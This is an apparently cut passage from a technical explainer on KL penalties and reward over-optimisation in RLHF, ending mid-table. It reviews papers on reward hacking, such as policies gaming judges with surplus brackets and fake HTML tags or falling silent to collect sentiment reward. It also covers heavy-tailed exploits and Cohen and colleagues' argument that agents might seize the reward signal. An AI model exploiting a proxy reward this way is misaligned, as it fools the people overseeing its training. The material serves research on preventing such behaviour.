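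$$a-b\ln d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}}=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

The divergence at the peak is therefore e^(2a/b − 2). For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is its position.)

Rescaling each curve by its peak removes a and b. If u is d divided by its value at the peak, the PPO curve becomes u(1 − ln u) and the best-of-n curve becomes u(2 − u). For each method, the share of the maximum gain kept at a wrong divergence therefore depends only on u for every reward model that fits the formula.

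| Divergence, relative to the peak | PPO: share of maximum gain | Best-of-n: share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

With PPO, a developer who ends up at half or twice the best divergence loses less than a tenth of the gain. The PPO formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse, or needed an extra coefficient.

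These curves are predictive in the weaker sense that researchers can fit a few runs and forecast others. The best evidence is for best-of-n, where the team chose the formula with data only up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000. For PPO, they extrapolated from the early part of each run, but they had already seen full runs when they chose the formula. Across the PPO runs, a single value of a suited all proxy sizes while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaks at a higher divergence with a larger proxy. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

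The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d at large divergences, but no formula fitted it satisfactorily.

Gao and colleagues also ask why the gold reward falls. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold scores and the noise are normally distributed, the expected gold score rises by a fixed fraction of every increase in the proxy score. Selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise, so the gold score lags behind, but its expected value never falls. A fall requires either noise with a different distribution, such as a heavy-tailed one, or a reward model that misjudges responses unlike those it was trained on. The team thinks the latter was mainly responsible.

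### Switching the penalty on

In the one experiment with a KL penalty, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, and the team varied the penalty's coefficient. In runs with a large coefficient, the divergence levelled off during training. The penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, but runs with different coefficients, including zero, had the same gold reward when they reached the same divergence. Gao and colleagues liken the penalty's effect on gold reward to early stopping.

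If that holds in general, the penalty affects gold reward only by determining where the policy ends up on a fixed curve. Whether it helps depends on where the preference reward would otherwise have taken the policy. For example, a run without the penalty might end at four times the divergence at which gold reward peaks, keeping 61% of the maximum gain. A penalty that holds the run at the peak raises this to 100%. A penalty so strong that the run settles at a sixteenth of the peak divergence leaves it with 60%, slightly worse than no penalty. The effects of the two terms therefore do not add, though a single curve describes the result. To use that curve, a developer would also need to know the divergence at which a run settles for each β. The team plotted this relationship but did not fit a formula to it.

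At the same divergence, runs with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without it. Since a policy has only one average proxy reward, the two kinds of run must have produced different policies. The penalty therefore has a different effect from stopping early, although the two look alike in gold reward, and it leaves a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. This is why the team left the penalty out of its other experiments.

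The proxy result agrees with theory. The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence, so a run that trains to equilibrium under the penalty should come closer to that optimum than a run that only passes through the same divergence during training.

In this invented example, two policies can have the same gold reward and divergence but different proxy rewards. Suppose responses vary independently in three ways: correct or incorrect, bulleted or plain, and British or American spelling. The reference policy produces each option half the time. The gold reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward equals the gold reward plus 0.61 if the response has bullets. Neither reward depends on spelling.

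| | Tilted policy at β = 0.72 | Early-stopped policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 80% |
| Bulleted | 70% | 50% |
| British spelling | 50% | 70% |
| KL divergence | 0.275 nats | 0.275 nats |
| Mean gold reward | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean proxy reward | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The early-stopped policy's spelling has drifted, although this earned it no preference reward. The penalty discourages such drift because a change that adds divergence without raising the preference reward lowers the combined reward. But the tilted policy uses the divergence it saves on spelling to add bullets, which raise only the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can accumulate divergence through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, but they did not check whether their unpenalised runs had done so.

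The comparison has other weaknesses. It used only one policy size and one proxy size, and the authors saw evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. The runs without the penalty were also still restrained, because PPO limits each update, which in a well-tuned implementation makes the policy diverge much more slowly from the initial policy. The authors say they do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

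Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance, and it widened the gap between the gold and proxy rewards. Those results do not support his claim on either measure.

### The disagreement over the extra steps

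When Gao posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one reader was shocked that the KL penalty and early stopping produced different policies between which the gold model "happens to be indifferent". The reader argued that the two methods could not keep giving equal gold reward as the proxy improved, because a very large proxy trained on a great deal of data would be nearly identical to the gold model. If the penalty gave more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence, it would then have to give more gold reward per nat too.

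Gao replied that he had no great answer, but he guessed that runs with a high penalty take many more steps to reach the same divergence, and that "those extra steps do something weird". He suggested that the higher proxy reward might come entirely from additional exploitation during those steps, in which case it would vanish once reward models became good enough.

For a near-perfect proxy, the reader's account predicts that gold reward under the penalty rises to meet the proxy reward, while Gao's predicts that the penalty's advantage on the proxy disappears. The formula for the optimal policy supports the reader's account, because the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence, whether the reward model is good or bad. Its advantage would disappear only if early-stopped policies were already optimal for their divergence. However, the formula describes the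 policy once optimisation has finished, and Gao's guess is about how the policy changes during training.

In another exchange under leogao's post, someone asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence. The team replied that they had only observed the gold curves overlapping, and that they were less confident in this result than in the paper's others. They had no data on how far a penalised policy was from an early-stopped one at the same divergence. The effect had not appeared with some other hyperparameters, though the team had also seen it in other environments.

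### Later tests of the penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm's instructions, using GPT-4.1-Nano to supply the preferences and later to judge the trained models against reference responses. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training and searched for the best strength of each method.

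| Win rate against reference responses | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalised runs did better than the unpenalised runs at all three sizes. This is evidence against the view that quality depends only on the divergence reached, since an unpenalised run stopped at the right point would then do as well as any penalised run. The evidence is limited because the table does not compare policies at equal divergence, and because the search over penalty strengths gave the penalised runs several chances to do well.

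The algorithms also differed, which could explain the conflict. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO with a single update per batch, in which PPO's clip never takes effect, so their runs without the penalty lacked the limit that slowed the 2022 runs. The KL penalty may add little to PPO but a good deal to an algorithm without an active clip, which would also fit the warning about hyperparameters. These two papers alone are not enough to tell, because they also differ in models, data and judges.

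The reference resets in the table test more directly whether gold reward follows a single curve. At regular intervals, the code replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy, and the penalty then measures divergence from that copy. In theory this only weakens the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, it adds another r/β to the log-probabilities, so i rounds at strength β end at the same tilted policy as one round at β/i. Ackermann and colleagues checked this on summarising Reddit posts, with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they plotted gold score against divergence from the initial policy over a range of β, and no β matched the runs with resets. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets, compared with 62.2% for a tuned, fixed penalty. A Qwen model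 with 1.5 billion parameters showed no such gain, scoring 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

This means the curve Gao and colleagues found depends on the training procedure as well as the reward model, so the reward model and the divergence are not enough to predict the gold reward. It does not contradict their measurements, because they never tried resets.

Ackermann and colleagues' account of what happens during extra training steps is nearly the opposite of Gao's guess. In a run with resets, the gradient was large at the start of each round, while the reward was climbing, and shrank after the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the proxy's predictions about the policy's current outputs came closer to the gold model's preferences. Their explanation is that long training settles the policy in a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely change its reward, and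 that sharp peaks in a proxy are likely to be errors. The method in the last row of the table explicitly favours flat regions by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient length from the objective. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions instead of text, and they concede that a proxy could also be wrong in flat regions.

In their mathematics experiments, the penalty's effect depended on the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, once with rewards from an automatic check of the answer and once with rewards from a language model acting as judge.

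| Test accuracy, 1.5B model | No penalty | KL penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 72.9% | 72.4% | −0.5 points |
| Language model as judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | +53.6 points |

When trained against a judge, models without regularisation learned to produce surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised their scores. The penalty prevented most of the damage. The automatic check left little to exploit, and with it the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The effect of the KL penalty across these rows therefore can't be represented by a single number.

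Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also varied the KL penalty's coefficient and measured the results with a gold reward model. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 0.8 and 2.7 billion, and the policy was Alpaca-7B. At every coefficient they tried, the gold reward rose consistently only near the starting policy. With their own method, it kept rising at larger divergences. This method also trains the reward model to predict which tokens appear in its training data, and assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that would not appear there. Other tokens keep their ordinary value, however far they take the policy from the reference.

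The method targets responses that the proxy scores inaccurately. Dai and colleagues found that the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only tokens typical of its training data, and on 58.1% when they did not. Divergence from the reference policy is only a rough guide to the proxy's accuracy. A policy can move far from the reference while still producing responses that the proxy scores accurately, or move only slightly and produce responses that it scores inaccurately. A KL penalty does not distinguish between these cases, which may be why changing its coefficient did not improve the gold reward at larger distances.

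The choice of algorithm may matter less for the proxy reward than for the gold reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varied the penalty coefficient for PPO and its own, quite different algorithm, and plotted the final proxy score against the final divergence on held-out prompts. The two algorithms produced nearly the same curve on both datasets, as would be expected if both came close to the tilted policy. The plots do not include a gold score.

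### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation in DPO even though it has no separate reward model and does not sample from the policy during training, so the policy never searches for outputs that a proxy overrates. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log ratios. They tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. As β fell and the divergence grew, win rates rose and then declined.

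Performance could also decline during a single run. With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. A developer using DPO with a small β therefore has reason to stop early as well. Larger models and models trained with IPO were less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

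Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's PPO formula to these win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, and Gao's best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d. The data therefore support a hump when win rate is plotted against d, but they don't distinguish the PPO formula from the best-of-n one. The fit is also little evidence about the mechanism, because a formula found for PPO also fits training without reinforcement learning.

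The cause in DPO is probably different. The loss depends only on responses that appear in the training pairs, and it can leave the probability of everything else undetermined. In the paper's smallest example, the data contain one vote for response 1 over response 2 and one vote the other way. Splitting the probability equally between them minimises the loss, but so does moving nearly all the probability to a third response that nobody has judged. In a toy problem with short sequences of actions, small networks trained with all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. PPO's KL penalty applies to any response the policy generates, including these. DPO's derivation starts from the same combined reward, but its β only scales the log ratios of responses in the data.

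### How much divergence the preference data can support

The 2022 curves do not show how the best divergence depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues varied the amount and found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped after that, but they found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, arguing that the achievable gain in gold reward grows, up to a constant, as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

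The argument assumes that each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability p. The average gain over a base policy that is independent of the rewards then has two upper bounds.

The divergence sets one ceiling. A standard inequality for KL divergence gives, for every positive number t,

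$$\text{gain}\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the same square root as in the small-tilt formula, but here it limits the gold reward of any policy, however it was trained.

The data set the other ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best conceivable policy picks the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones, and the largest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. Together the ceilings give

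$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. Because taking a square root halves the logarithm, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large.

Increasing divergence beyond ln(2pM) therefore cannot increase the gold reward. Each doubling of the data raises that limit by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Because p is unknown for real prompts, the formula indicates how a divergence budget should grow with the dataset, but not how large it should be.

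To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from a fixed policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached by best-of-n and by the tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 responses. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. Lines in M or √M fitted far worse.

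A line in log M fitted nearly as well as √log M, and for the smallest proxy the data were not enough to distinguish the two. This is unsurprising, because √ln M rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 over the whole range and is almost linear in ln M there. For both larger proxies with noise-free labels, however, √log M predicted significantly better.

The similar results for best-of-n and the tilted policy suggest that the amount of data limits the gain in much the same way for any method of optimisation. But Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Best-of-n over 8,192 responses reaches a divergence of only 8.0 nats, and the pool would probably miss very rare exploits that reinforcement learning might find. They also measured the height of the peak, whereas the advice on how far to let the policy diverge comes from the theory.

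In the theory, optimising the proxy further eventually stops raising the gold reward but never lowers it. This is because the theory's proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, so any policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that fall short of this ideal.

### What an average gold score leaves out

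These curves all describe the average gold reward or win rate over many prompts. They predict that average within a given training procedure, but individual prompts can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", which a 1.2-billion-parameter policy answered and a 12-million-parameter proxy scored. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

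The gold model thus rated the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's correct answer. A synthetic gold standard measures how much is lost by optimising a proxy for that standard, but not the additional error from any mismatch between the standard and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their set-up.

The curves also don't show how the policy achieves its score. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its log ratio under their DPO models better in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference. A strong constraint kept the total change small, but length predicted more of that change. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the relation between divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation remained. Two policies with the same gold score may therefore differ in the length of their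 responses, and they may also differ in variety. When a forum reader asked about the spread of the policy's outputs, Gao's team had no data to hand, but recalled that entropy typically falls roughly linearly over training, and less smoothly than the divergence grows.

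## When a small KL divergence allows a large change in behaviour

The KL divergence depends only on how probable the policy's outputs are under the policy and the reference model, not on how much harm those outputs do. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy behaves nearly as well as the reference, which is the assumption behind using the KL penalty as a safeguard.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of response with probability q. If training raises this to p and leaves all other proportions as they were, the KL divergence is

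$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 1% therefore gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the average penalty is less than 0.002 points. Over a million conversations, the expected number of such responses rises from one to 10,000. The penalty is the same whether they are harmless jokes or instructions for making a poison. A policy that always gave this response would have a divergence of ln(1/q), or 13.8 nats.

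If a property of a response is scored from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality says that its average can change by at most √(KL/2). This limit is 0.1 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it is 1, the full range of the scale, so it no longer restricts the change, and best-of-1,000 sampling already reaches 5.9 nats. The inequality also gives no limit for properties measured on an unbounded scale.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

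Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards without an upper limit. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. What matters in their analysis is how quickly extreme values become rare when the reference policy writes the responses. A variable X has a heavy tail if

$$e^{sx}\,\Pr(X>x)\to\infty\quad\text{as }x\to\infty,\ \text{for every }s>0$$

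so that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and financial returns are often modelled this way. Otherwise the tail is light, as with a normal distribution.

Their central theorem applies when the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy. For any target reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy has a mean proxy reward above the target while staying within that divergence of the reference policy. Their proof uses a policy that moves a tiny amount of probability onto outputs with extreme proxy rewards. For example, the reference policy might have a 1/t³ chance of a proxy reward above t, which the new policy raises to 1/√t.

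| t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest possible gain at this KL if the tail were exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 0.28 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 | 0.10 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the proxy reward grows a hundredfold while the divergence shrinks to a fiftieth of its value. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, it can change by at most 0.01 in the top row and 0.0001 in the bottom one, because the policy departs from the reference only that fraction of the time. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which a very high proxy reward brings no more utility than leaving the model alone. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good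 one when it becomes a target.

The last column shows why the tail matters. Moving probability c/t onto rewards above t raises the expected reward by about c and adds roughly (c/t) × ln(1/Pr(U > t)) nats of KL divergence. With an exponential tail, the logarithm equals t, so the divergence stays near c however large t is. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t increases.

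Increasing β does not fix this. The formula for the tilted policy divides by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. When the reward has a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every β, and the combined reward has no maximum. The same theorem applies to harm. If the harm done by the reference policy's responses has a heavy tail, then for any small divergence and any limit on average harm, some policy at that divergence exceeds the limit.

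### Why training may not get there

In practice, responses have limited length, so a reward model's scores have a maximum and the infinities disappear. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to the maximum.

A developer can also impose a maximum by clipping the score. If rewards lie in a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in expected reward to R√(KL/2), so catastrophic Goodhart at tiny divergences is impossible. But clipping does harm when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

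The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them. In the top row of the table, the extreme responses have a reference probability of one in a trillion, so a PPO run would almost certainly never sample one unless it first learned milder exploits that gradually made them more likely. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would grow together during training, in which case utility might grow too.

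They are more worried about code that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' code did. Light-tailed utility can then rise only to a fixed limit, and they suspect that it would end up near its starting value. They argue informally that a policy at its divergence limit can still raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more severe. It can stay within the limit by exploiting less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall, and once exploits earn very high reward, letting quality fall loses less reward than exploiting less often. They offer this as a conjecture and did not train a policy to test it.

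### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the tails are light, the error X is independent of utility V, and V has no upper limit. The optimal policy's average utility then grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. This is because the tilted policy's weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so if V and X are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent after the tilt. V therefore has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β.

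For example, suppose the utility V and the reward model's error X are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. At β = 0.5, average utility rises by 2 and average error by 8, at a divergence of 10 nats. A perfect reward model would have raised average utility by 4.5 at the same divergence. Most of the divergence therefore goes into raising the error, but utility still rises.

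The argument works only if the average of exp(X/β) is finite for every β, which is true when the tail is thinner than exponential. As worded, the theorem covers all light tails, but an exactly exponential tail is an exception because the average becomes infinite below some value of β.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In one of the paper's examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is perfect except on mediocre responses, those with utility between −1 and 1. There its errors are normal, average zero and have a larger variance than utility does. Selecting for very high proxy reward then picks mediocre responses with lucky errors, since luck reaches a high score more easily than merit. Average utility does not keep rising. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, because responses at the top of the mediocre range need the least luck.)

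The fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores is also evidence against independence, since independent, light-tailed errors would not have caused it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors also tended to have low utility, though they cannot rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF has worked despite faulty rewards.

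To measure the tails, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, whose plots were ambiguous. The result on Llama's texts is more relevant to RLHF, because a policy in RLHF writes text much more like Llama's than like random tokens.

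The team could learn little from sampling about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for finding adversarial prompts. The best string scored 2.24 under Starling, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points of reward at a divergence of 13.35 nats, far less reward per nat than it would gain by selecting Llama's better responses.

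This is fairly good evidence that a policy cannot get huge rewards from these two models with a tiny divergence. It is weaker evidence about the error, which the team did not measure separately. A search also cannot cover every possible string. Rewards from sources other than a neural network, such as profits, could have quite different tails.

### A reference policy that only imitates

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, find a problem with the reference policy that clipping would not solve, since the utility in their analysis already lies between 0 and 1. Developers would like the model to stay close to people they trust, but the penalty measures its distance from a model that imitates people imperfectly.

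Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitator doesn't have enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard of training. A policy that takes the action 10% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes the action.

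Their theorem shows how large this effect can be with an ideal imitator, a Bayesian one that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves. The starting weight of each hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it, as in Solomonoff induction. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered by adding the instruction "if event E happens, switch to maximising the reward". If E has never happened, the altered hypothesis has made the same predictions as the original, so past data cannot count against it, and its only disadvantage is the lower starting weight that comes from its extra length.

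If the addition takes 30 bits, the altered hypotheses together make up at least 2⁻³⁰ of the imitator's belief. A policy that follows them after E therefore has a total divergence of at most 30 ln 2, or about 21 nats, no matter how long it goes on acting or how careful the trusted people were. So once something simple and unprecedented happens, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward at a divergence limited by the length of a short program.

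More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

To conclude that near-maximal reward is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues must also assume that an agent with an imperfect reward could reach the maximum only by unsafe means, such as taking control of the reward signal. They defend this assumption using earlier work. Because Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute and a trained network may generalise differently, they looked for the same pattern in a real language model.

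### The silent teacher

In the experiment, a policy wrote the teacher's side of a conversation and the Mixtral-8x7B base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the policy a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. The base model was also the reference policy. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty with a constant β. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised β enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They then replaced the penalty with a network design that keeps the total divergence of each episode within a fixed budget, and trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

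With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to produce empty turns. An empty teacher turn tends to bring an empty reply, which the classifier scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it added almost no divergence. The policy also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the spacing change, and the policy did not always establish silence, though it used nearly all of the budget on producing it.

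With a total budget of 10 nats, empty turns were about as frequent in longer episodes as in shorter ones. With 20 nats, they were more frequent in longer episodes, even though spreading the same budget over more tokens lowers the divergence per token. The total divergence was more informative than the average per token.

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's transcripts better than the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time.

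A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the base model does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it, as the theory predicts. This is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which they could not inspect. The experiment also covers only one task, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had not learned to earn much reward. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, so the experiment does not test that step of the theorem.

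### A pessimistic reference

Their proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic Bayesian imitator as the reference policy. It keeps every hypothesis with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses.

Suppose two equally likely hypotheses remain. Under one, the teacher stays silent 1% of the time, and under the other, the teacher never does. Averaging them gives silence a probability of 0.5%, so a policy that chooses silence for one turn uses 5.3 nats of its KL budget. The pessimistic imitator gives silence zero probability, so no finite budget allows it. The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, provided that the true description of that person is among the hypotheses kept. This holds with high probability if the cut-off is low enough. A policy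 that stays within a KL budget of the imitator is then guaranteed to stay within the same budget of the person.

The drawback is that the probabilities no longer add up to one. In the example, speaking gets 99% and silence 0%, and the remaining 1% of the time the system has to stop and ask a human for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that such requests become rare over time, but someone must still be available to answer them. The method would also limit how far a system could surpass the people it learned from, and nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it. An ensemble of models is an obvious candidate, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

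### Penalties that grow faster than KL

Other measures of departure from the reference policy can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the actions that gained it were under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximise the reward gain probability. When maximising the reward is dangerous, this is the wrong result even if the reference policy perfectly copies a trusted person, and the trained policy can take actions that person would never take.

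Chi-squared divergence errs in the other direction. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's outputs, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. Chi-squared divergence also limits how much the average of a property can change, even if the property is unbounded. If the property has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, its average can change by at most σ√χ². In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence runs from 10⁸ in the top row to 10¹⁶ in the bottom one, so keeping it small would have prevented the large gains. This bound doesn't help when the tails are so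 heavy that the variance is infinite.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this limit into a guarantee about gold reward. They assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. After rescaling both to a standard deviation of 1, the part of the proxy that gold reward does not explain has variance 1 − ρ², so training can inflate its average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Anything the proxy gains beyond that must come from gold reward:

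$$\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The three-response example, with its ordinary response, good response and rare exploit, has a correlation of 0.40. Its tilted policies give the following results.

| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed change in mean gold reward | Actual change |
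|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | at least +0.012 | +0.015 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.09 | at least −0.053 | −0.047 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 51.1 | at least −0.93 | −0.68 |

At β = 2, the formula proves that training has raised the gold reward, using only the proxy gain, the divergence and statistics from the reference policy. It doesn't prove this at β = 1, where the gold reward has fallen. But ρ is hard to estimate. If a sample of 100 responses happened to contain no exploit, the proxy and gold rewards would agree perfectly, and a developer who concluded that ρ was 1 would expect every gain in proxy reward to come with a gain in gold reward.

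Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares, because in many tasks small changes in action add up to a large change in the situations an agent reaches. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise divergence between the distributions of situations and actions that the two policies visit. Estimating this divergence requires a second network. The table gives the median gold reward over five seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better.

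| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
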